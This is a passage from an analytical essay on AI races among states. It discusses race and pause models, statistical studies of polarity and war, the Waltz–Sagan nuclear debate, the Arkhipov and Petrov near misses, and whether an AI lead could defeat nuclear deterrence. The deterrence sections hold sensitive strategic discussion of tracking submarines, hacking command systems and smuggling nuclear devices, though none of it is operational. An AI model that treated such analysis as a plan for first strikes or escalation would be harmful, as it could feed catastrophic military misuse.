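Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive because its enemy fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth 0, the loss from disaster no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* makes both sides more careful. The suicide region therefore depends on the assumption that the loser of the AI race has no second strike. If the loser's nuclear forces would survive, it would presumably keep much of its independence and have less to fear from coming second. Tan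 shows that sharing the prize also reduces this fear. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 45 per cent of the benefits, neither player would deploy earlier than a planner who counted both sides' losses.

Nuclear forces aside, the comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. When a safe system is worth 60, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then lose nothing. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will deploy. The result depends heavily on what each player expects of its rival. Inspections might help for a while by showing that the rival was far from ready. Tan warns that they could have the opposite effect near the end, when a country that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

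Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add the option to pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that each choose whether to pause or to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, the outcome depends on how far one leads the other. Two states that are nearly level tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A close contest could therefore make an accident more likely, even if it makes an attack less likely, as Katzke and Futerman suggest.

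The models differ over what each state wants most. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes those who favour racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side most wants to race while the other holds back, and so races whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead see a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides most want mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to. They think this holds for superintelligence because even the winner could lose control of its system or see a small group use it to take over the country. If they are right, reliable inspections might be enough to stop the race. If leaders still prefer winning alone, an agreement would also need penalties that work against a country about to become much stronger.

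## The case that conduct matters more than distribution

Roussel and colleagues' model of AI competition always has two states, but whether they pause or race depends partly on how much each fears a catastrophe. Some scholars think international politics works similarly. They accept that the distribution of power limits what states can do, but they think whether there is a war depends more on what governments want, how much risk their leaders will accept and how well they control their armed forces.

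Nineteenth-century Europe is a good example because the number of great powers hardly changed while their behaviour did. From 1815 to 1853 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia fought no war with one another. They met at congresses to settle disputes, and each accepted some limits on what it could take. From 1854 to 1871 the same five powers fought four wars among themselves. The historian Paul Schroeder credited the long peace largely to new rules and habits the powers adopted after Napoleon's defeat. A structuralist can reply that exhaustion after the Napoleonic wars also helped keep the peace, and that Prussia was growing stronger by the 1860s.

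The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 1995 that we can infer little from the number of weapons a state has until we know how the states involved regard each other. His example was that Americans worry more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about five hundred British ones.

### The statistical record

In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published "Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965", an early and influential statistical test of whether the distribution of capability among major powers is related to war. Using data from Singer's Correlates of War project, they calculated each major power's share of the group's population, industry and military strength at roughly five-year intervals, and measured how unequal the shares were. They then compared this inequality with the amount of war in the years that followed, counted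 in *nation-months* (a ten-month war between two states counts as twenty).

The results linked greater concentration of capability to more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Singer and Deutsch had argued in 1964 that many powers are safer than few, so the twentieth-century result contradicted Singer's own earlier position. Either something else changed between the two centuries or the pattern is due to chance, which is quite possible because five-year intervals give only about fifteen observations per century.

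Their index, called CON, also has a limitation that matters for this debate. If *n* powers have shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then

CON = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*)].

The concentration index, CON, is 0 when all powers have equal capabilities and 1 when one power has everything. Suppose there are five powers. If one has 60 per cent of all capabilities and the others have 10 per cent each, CON is 0.50. If two have 44 per cent each and the others have 4 per cent each, it is 0.49. The index therefore can't distinguish one dominant power from two, and Waltz and Wohlforth disagree about which of those is more stable.

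Later tests disagreed. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. That curve could explain why linear tests disagree, since a straight line would slope up over one range and down over another. But it doesn't fit Singer's reversal neatly. Wayman reports that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, so the most destructive wars of the period followed low readings. Mansfield counted wars, whereas Singer and his colleagues measured the amount of fighting. Lee Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, reviewed almost four decades of research using CON and found the results inconsistent. They blamed the arguments connecting the index to war, which they thought were often implausible or illogical,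 rather than the index itself.

*Measuring Systemic Polarity* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1975) used about 150 years of alliance data and found no relationship between how tightly knit the alliance blocs were and how much major-power war began in a five-year period. In the twentieth century, there was somewhat more war when there were more pairs of blocs. The correlation was 0.32, so the number of pairs accounted for about a tenth of the variation in war.

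He then offered a reason why such relationships might be weak. Waltz thought the uncertainty of a world with many powers leads to miscalculation, while others thought it makes governments careful. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, objected that both sides assumed all leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way, when some like to gamble and others don't.

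A made-up example shows how this could hide the effect of polarity. Suppose a war in a world of two powers gives a leader an even chance of ending up with 50 or 40. In a world of many powers, nobody knows who will join in, so the leader has an even chance of ending up with 90 or 0. Both gambles average 45. A cautious leader, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the result, would value the first gamble at about 45 and the second at about 22. A gambler, whose satisfaction rises with the square of the result, would value them at about 45 and 64. If peace is worth 44, the cautious leader fights only in the two-power world. If peace is worth 50, the gambler fights only in the world of many powers. Researchers who lump these leaders and disputes together may find that the number of powers makes no difference, although it changed each leader's decision.

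In the 1978 study, Bueno de Mesquita measured how many blocs there were and how tight and separate they were. He found no support for the usual hypotheses about polarity, but he found that the occurrence and length of twentieth-century wars were closely linked to *increases* in tightness. Tightening is a structural change, so his results don't show that structure is irrelevant.

Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) tested the role of risk more directly. *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers* examined pairs of rival great powers from 1816 to 1975 to find what made one start a militarised dispute with the other. The effect of the international system depended on leaders' willingness to take risks. Arms races, shifts in power between the two rivals and their past disputes also mattered. Scarborough (1988), in *Polarity, Power, and Risk in International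 Disputes*, similarly argued that polarity influences the outcome of a dispute through the leader's attitude to risk.

The result that counts most against the structural view comes from Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict* (1988). They studied European crises from 1816 to 1965 and found that the incentives of individual governments helped to predict war, but the distribution of power, the number of blocs and how tight those blocs were did not.

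Waltz could reasonably object that these studies did not test his theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman counted coalitions, and they acknowledge that by his definition only the world after 1945 was bipolar. Wayman treats the system as bipolar in power whenever two states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities, which makes it bipolar about two-thirds of the time between 1815 and 1965. Waltz called the system multipolar in many of the years Wayman counts as bipolar, so Wayman's finding that wars were smaller in those years (three-quarters were small, against a quarter in the other years) is not clear support for Waltz's theory.

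The measures of alliances are even worse. Wayman compared nine of them and found that some were unrelated or negatively related to one another. The 1950s had the most bipolar alliances since Napoleon by his own measure, but were among the most multipolar decades by Bueno de Mesquita's, which also covers small states, partly because there were many more countries. Bueno de Mesquita's count for 1960 gives an alliance cluster consisting of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO.

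The basic problem is the lack of cases, which better measures would not solve. Wars between major powers began in only 6 of the 140 years for which Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had complete data, too few to estimate their fullest model. Waltz counted one bipolar system since Napoleon, followed by one unipolar system. Powell (1996) added that claims linking the distribution of power to war had generally lacked a formal basis, so it was often unclear what pattern to expect in the data. The record is good evidence against any simple law that a certain number of powers brings peace, but it is weak evidence that the number has no effect.

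### Why the Cold War cannot settle it

Bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived together, so the Cold War peace could be due to either. Exhaustion after the Second World War and the growing aversion to war that Mueller emphasises could also explain it. Even before 1945, with neither bipolarity nor nuclear weapons to restrain them, the United States and Russia had never fought a major war against each other.

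The start and end of the period allow a rough comparison between the effects of bipolarity and those of nuclear weapons. Until around 1960 the Soviet Union could not be confident of hitting American cities after absorbing an attack, so bipolarity existed for some years without a secure second strike on both sides. The superpowers avoided open war even then, although Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea. Since 1991 nuclear weapons have existed without a bipolar system, and the great powers have still not fought one another. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, but they kept it small. The later evidence suggests that nuclear weapons account for much of this restraint, though it covers only a few decades and a few pairs of states.

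Waltz's own views moved in that direction. In 1979 he treated bipolarity as the main cause of the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that the slow spread of such weapons would make states more careful. By the end of the 1980s he thought the chance of a major war between nuclear-armed states was close to zero. If he was right, the number of great powers matters much less than he had once believed. That would not by itself support the conduct view, because he thought the weapons would restrain leaders of very different characters.

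Huth and colleagues found that nuclear weapons had no consistent effect on whether great powers started disputes. This doesn't contradict Waltz directly, because most such disputes are threats or clashes that stop well short of war. Governments may even take more small risks when they are confident nobody wants a big war.

### Waltz and Sagan

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, challenged Waltz in a debate published as a book in 1995. Waltz thought nuclear deterrence was easy because leaders don't need to be wise, or to calculate precisely, to see that attacking a nuclear-armed country could get several of their own cities destroyed. He argued that even a small arsenal deters, since an attacker can't be sure of destroying every weapon. He therefore expected new nuclear states to become cautious, whether they were democracies or dictatorships.

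Sagan replied that governments control nuclear weapons only through military organisations, which have their own routines, loyalties and interests. Officers may favour preventive war because they expect war sooner or later and prefer to fight it on their own terms. They may neglect unglamorous work such as hiding missiles so that they survive to be used in a second strike. They may also cover up mistakes, so that nobody learns from them.

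To explain accidents, Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding complexity. One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring error at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

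Waltz answered that the accidents had not led to war and that leaders had remained careful after all the false alarms. Sagan thought this argument relied too much on good outcomes. They were partly talking about different dangers, since Waltz was explaining why a president would not choose nuclear war, while Sagan was explaining how one could begin without that choice. Sagan's account also complicates the view that conduct matters more than distribution, because it implies that a prudent leader is not enough to prevent war.

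### Two near misses

Writers often cite two incidents as evidence that one person's judgement prevented nuclear war. Both happened, but popular accounts go beyond what the documents support.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. American naval records confirm this. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Our knowledge of what happened on board comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer whose recollections became widely known in 2002. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, out of contact with Moscow and possibly convinced that war had begun, and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo.

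We can be confident that a nuclear weapon was aboard a submarine under great pressure, but not that Vasili Arkhipov's refusal prevented its launch. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire, and Arkhipov was the only one who voted against it. Orlov describes no vote. He says Savitsky calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov himself, in a 1997 account, placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it firing warning shots that a captain could have mistaken for an attack. Some other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky seriously meant to fire.

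The second incident took place on 26 September 1983, less than a month after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

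Yuri Votintsev, a senior Soviet commander, confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s, so Petrov's word isn't the only evidence for it. But Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His report would have gone to people who were also waiting for radar confirmation. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack, so he may have prevented a nuclear war or only fifteen very frightening minutes.

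The two cases support the view that conduct matters more than distribution, because in each a person under pressure could have acted differently without any change in the distribution of power. They also support Sagan, since the danger came from lost communications, untested technology and officers who had to guess.

### How much was luck?

Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, argued in "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017) that historians and officials too readily credit deterrence and careful management when crises end well. Some crises ended well for reasons nobody controlled, or because somebody ignored a procedure. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and happened to be on B-59. Petrov said that a colleague with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as real. Counting every survived crisis as proof of good control will make us overconfident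 in the next one.

A simple calculation supports him. If the annual chance of nuclear war between great powers has been a constant *r* since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |

The clean record makes a yearly risk of 4 per cent hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence about whether the risk was 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, a tenfold difference. The risk surely varied from year to year, which makes it even harder to tell what kept the peace.

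If the world avoided nuclear war in 1962 simply by luck, bipolarity and President Kennedy's caution both deserve less credit than they usually get. Pelopidas's argument also has a limit, because a near miss such as the Petrov case could mean either that disaster was close or that one of several safeguards worked.

### The structuralist reply

Waltz never claimed to predict single events. A structural theory might imply that crises are more common or more severe under one distribution of power than under another. Petrov's judgement mattered in 1983 because two hostile superpowers had missiles that could reach each other's territory in half an hour, and in a different system there might have been no alarm for him to judge.

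Structure can also influence which leaders are prudent and which stay in power. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because they thought he took reckless gambles abroad. John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan disagreed with their Soviet counterparts about nearly everything, yet all of them avoided direct war. Their shared position is a likely reason such different leaders behaved similarly.

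This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few near misses refute structural theory. But testing a claim about tendencies takes many cases, and six years of major-power war are too few. The theory also includes no estimate of how strong the tendency is. Wayman, who was sympathetic to both Waltz and his opponents, found no correlation between polarity and war large enough to explain half the variation.

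The best statistical studies arguably support neither side outright. Huth and colleagues say that leaders' attitudes to risk mediate the effects of the system, meaning that the two work together: a system that tempts risk-takers is dangerous when risk-takers are in charge. Conduct seems to decide a large part of the outcome, but nobody has measured it well enough to say that it always matters more than distribution.

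### What each side would expect of AI developers

AI companies may offer a better test than great powers do, because they make decisions about pace and safety every few months. Structuralists would expect developers with equally close rivals to behave more and more alike, whatever their founding ideals, while someone who puts conduct first would expect lasting differences. Sagan's argument implies that careful companies will have serious failures too.

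| What happens | If distribution matters most | If conduct matters most | If organisations fail regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers face the same rivals but have different leaders | They end up with similar policies | Their policies stay different | Both have serious accidents |
| A company in a close race slows down for safety | It soon speeds up again, or loses ground | It keeps to the slower pace, and some rivals may follow | Little changes unless it also fixes its procedures |
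| A company gets a new chief executive but no new rivals | Little changes | Its policies change noticeably | Old routines mostly continue |
| Several new developers catch up with the leaders | Pace and caution change across the industry | The effect depends on who they are | There are more places for an accident to happen |

Some cases would be more informative than others. If a company that is two years ahead decides to pause, both sides can explain it, since in Waltz's market analogy a dominant firm has room to indulge its preferences. A pause by a company with a rival a month behind would count for more, especially if the company lost customers or its lead as a result. If the rival then slowed down too, it would matter whether it was following an example or whether both companies feared the same new law. A pause by a company whose own system has just caused an accident is also a poor test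 of whether it would restrain itself in advance.

We would learn little about the risk from a year without a disaster, just as we cannot infer the yearly risk of nuclear war from 77 years without one. Records of false alarms, ignored warnings and systems that escaped their limits would be more useful if companies reported them honestly, which Sagan would not assume.

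## Can a lead in AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A government that expects to lose an AI race has most to fear if the winner could take away its nuclear deterrent. If a lead in AI makes that possible, one holder could dominate the rest, and those falling behind would have a reason to attack or sabotage the leader early, as in the bargaining example. If a lead doesn't make it possible, the United States and China would each stay roughly safe from conquest regardless of which had the better AI, and the number of AI holders would matter much less for war between great powers.

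Patell and Guest point out that to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a leader in AI would first have to cut the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. It would then have to turn its military advantage into lasting control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that a leader could do either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and deterrence, Winter-Levy noted that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies.

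### What a disarming attack has to achieve

A *splendid first strike* is an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. An attacker could also try to stop the enemy's leaders from sending the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched. The attacker would probably have to combine all of these, because each is very hard to do perfectly.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and a hundred missile launchers on trucks, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The attacker has only about a 22 per cent chance of destroying everything (0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. James Fearon, in his essay for Perry World House and RAND, doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate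 the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test.

On average, though, this attacker would miss only half a submarine and one launcher, and strategists disagree about how much that matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics see little value in destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the rest would still devastate the United States. Supporters of *damage limitation* reply that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Damage limitation has long been American policy, and the Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026) confirms that it still has a role in US strategy. If its supporters are right, AI could weaken deterrence long before it made a perfect strike possible, because a leader who expected to lose fewer cities would be more willing to risk escalation.

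### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. AI systems might combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that detects a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites with lasers can also detect submarines, even stationary ones, within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would see each submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

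AI can find missile submarines only if their signals are strong enough to separate from the noise. The attacker must also cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters near the Russian and Chinese coasts where its sensors would be easy to sabotage. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, and submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. The defender can also jam sensors, or create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the great powers could even move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

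After an earlier breakthrough in tracking submarines, the US Navy was fairly good at following Soviet ones from the 1960s to the 1980s, but it was never close to being able to sink them all at once. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

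Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. If 40 minutes pass between the last sighting of a launcher and the arrival of a warhead, a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI analysis cuts the delay to 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 300 square kilometres, which a few warheads might cover.

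Most of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, use tunnels and bridges for cover, and drive its trucks faster. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites, at a serious risk of escalation. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's, which is the sceptics' best argument about both submarines and launchers. That argument holds as long as hiding a weapon costs much less than finding it.

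### Missile defence

A nearly perfect missile defence would make a first strike easier, because it could intercept most of the weapons the attacker failed to destroy. Today's defences are far from that good. They have less than half an hour to detect a launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. Winter-Levy says that the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

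AI could predict a missile's path better, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps help design lighter interceptors. But it needs reliable data to learn what a decoy looks like, and a rival can spoil that data by behaving deceptively in missile tests. The rival can also launch many missiles at once, use missiles that change course in flight, or attack the missile defences directly.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike, and argues that even a perfect defence would not be enough. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon argues that a desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, since smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past the police. These measures would preserve deterrence,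 but a world in which governments hide bombs in each other's ports would be frightening, and an accident or a theft might be more likely there than a deliberate attack is now.

### Interference with command systems

An attacker could try to cut nuclear crews off from their government instead of destroying the weapons. The US command network consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes the network's modernisation as a shift from old analogue equipment to digital systems, which presumably gives hackers more to attack.

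Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way AI could help to attack a command system, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would need to get into several separate networks, stay there undetected and disable them all at once. It couldn't test its software on the real target without appearing to start a nuclear war, so it would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge. The effect would also be temporary. A successful cyberattack might delay retaliation for hours, and the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons in that time.

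Governments can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks, keep spare channels that run on different software, and give crews printed code tables. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Some governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to set off retaliation if its leaders had been killed. Pimpale is much more worried than Fearon about the other routes, but he also doubts that AI could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects AI to confuse or delay the defenders, or make them trust their warnings less.

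### Growth that outpaces rivals

Fearon argues that even if AI made one country enormously rich, without giving it any single new weapon, a much poorer nuclear power could still resist it. He cites North Korea, which has kept its government and its weapons programme despite having a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Between nuclear powers, he says, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a side with fewer resources can win if it cares more about the outcome.

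The comparison implies that a rich state with a lead in AI could still win a lot. Fearon accepts that better AI might decide a war over marginal territory, where neither side would risk its cities. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe a "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could wreck its rivals' infrastructure with cyberweapons or defeat them with drones while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Taiwan is the difficult case because neither the American nor the Chinese government would lose its own country there, but both care about the island a great deal, so it is hard to say which would risk more.

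Pimpale's answer to Fearon is stronger than an appeal to wealth alone. He thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and that the leader could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that have always been too expensive. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the side building missiles wins easily. If the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, the defender has the advantage.

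Pimpale's figures support less than that. Cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. A much richer country could still win at those prices, but its rival could respond with decoys that cost far less than a missile. At two American rocket companies for which he gives costs, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for 31 to 51 per cent. If AI reduced the first two to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale replies that even components are expensive mostly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which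 way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

He adds that accurate modern missiles could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout. He estimates that such a strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the moral revulsion that has restrained leaders. That estimate assumes that almost everything goes right. If one submarine escaped, its retaliation could kill millions on the attacker's side alone.

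### How confident each side is

Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI "could" or "might" do these things, and give no probability. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers it likely that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list "decisive wonder weapons" and a change in the global balance of power among five hard security problems that human-level AI could bring. Their list is a warning to prepare, not a forecast. Fearon thinks neither of the two is likely enough to justify a crash programme or an early attack.

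He is the most confident of the sceptics. He concludes that human-level AI will not undo the nuclear revolution, and he extends this to superintelligence. He allows one exception, an AI that can control people's minds, and says that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in that case. Patell and Guest find it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, and they cite forthcoming work in which Coates considers it unlikely.

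In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues reviewed both camps and judged the effect on international relations very hard to predict. They mention the view that people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it would apply equally to any claim about superintelligence. Fearon observes that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, no policy short of destroying all AI research makes sense.

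The speed of progress matters more than the final level of the technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast a lead turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes before the state has adapted, its deterrent is weak for a time. They say very rapid progress could change their conclusion. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which research on undersea sensing speeds up tenfold, so that by 2040 navies have technology otherwise expected at the end of the century. In that year, the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

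Rivals would at least notice a state filling the oceans with sensors or launching tens of thousands of interceptors. An AI that suddenly got much more out of existing satellite images would give no such warning, so mobile launchers could become vulnerable before their owner knew it. Even then, the attacker's forces would need time to use the advance. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says armed forces need years, not months, to absorb AI.

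The sceptics seem right about the next decade if AI improves slowly enough for governments to keep up, because a defender has many cheap countermeasures and an attacker needs nearly all of its methods to work at once. Their case is much weaker if AI improves suddenly.

### When a false belief is enough

A state may doubt its nuclear deterrent even when the deterrent still works. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI progress matter more for deterrence than the progress itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis.

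A government that trusts its second strike can treat a warning of incoming missiles as a possible mistake, because it can still retaliate if the warning proves true. If it believes a rival has used AI to find its submarines and launchers, it may fear losing them before it can respond. It may then decide to launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital. A missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in about 10 minutes, according to Pimpale. An officer in Petrov's position would have very little time to wait for ground radar.

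Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years. If its leaders would mistakenly launch in 1 out of 50 such alarms, the yearly risk of accidental war is 0.2 per cent, and the chance of getting through a century without one is about 82 per cent. If they fear that a rival could disarm them, and would therefore launch in 1 out of 10, the yearly risk rises to 1 per cent and the chance falls to about 37 per cent. The risk rises by the same amount even if the rival could not have disarmed them.

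Fear may also make governments use AI less carefully. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely than confident states to integrate AI in dangerous ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. The weaker nuclear powers would then have the strongest reason to automate, though their AI would probably be the least reliable.

A state that leads in AI would find it hard to dispel a rival's false fears, because it cannot prove that it has no secret way of tracking submarines. Fearon regards making forces harder to find as the rival's obvious response. But Winter-Levy points out that extra warheads and dispersed launchers also contribute to an arms race and a security dilemma, and that mobile launchers have more accidents when they drive faster.

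The opposite mistake is also possible, because an AI system could wrongly indicate to a president that it had located every Chinese weapon. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept this without question. In a partial precedent from October 1962, American commanders told President Kennedy that air strikes could probably destroy about 90 per cent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they could not promise to destroy them all. He chose a blockade partly for that reason. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely for similar reasons, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

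### What would change the assessment

Evidence that a navy could follow several missile submarines for weeks, despite their crews' best efforts to escape, would count heavily against the sceptics. So would a successful interceptor test against a large salvo with decoys that the defenders had never seen. Pimpale says that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Data on how well such satellites detect submarines at normal depth and speed would be informative, but governments would probably keep it secret. His argument about costs is easier to check. If rockets, satellites and interceptors become several times cheaper only in the leading country, the industrial route will deserve much more attention.

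The sceptics would gain support if AI proved as useful for deception as for detection, for example if cheap decoys kept fooling the best analysis systems. They would also gain support if threatened states adapted quickly, but the record on that is mixed. The Center for Global Security Research reported in January 2026 that the United States had not yet changed its strategic forces in response to Russia's new delivery systems or China's nuclear build-up, though it could plainly see both.

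Changes in how nuclear powers behave would be harder to interpret. If China kept its submarines close to home or put more missiles on launch-on-warning alert, that would show its leaders were worried, but not that submarines had become easy to detect at sea. The risk of war by mistake would rise whether or not the worry was justified.

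## How large and how lasting the leads are

Wohlforth's argument for a single leader assumes a lead so large that nobody hopes to close it, while the arguments about preventive war assume one that may soon shift. Figures from 2026 can support either assumption, depending on whether one measures the lead in chips, models, users or months.

### Measuring concentration

The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* is the usual measure of how much a few participants dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the participants' percentage shares. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so this market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index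 is above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026.

| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | – | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7 |
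| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

Model developers have many competitors, but they all depend on suppliers that have almost none. Each of the two leading states can also withhold supplies the other needs. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but a manufacturer can't make the chip without it.

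By country, Akimitsu's index for frontier models rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the last figure rests on only 23 models. We need the shares themselves to tell two equal powers from one dominant one, because both cases can produce similar scores. Two equal powers would score 5,000, while one state with 72 per cent, a second with 10 per cent and many tiny holders sharing the rest would score about 5,300. Singer and his colleagues' index for great powers had the same weakness.

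### The United States and China

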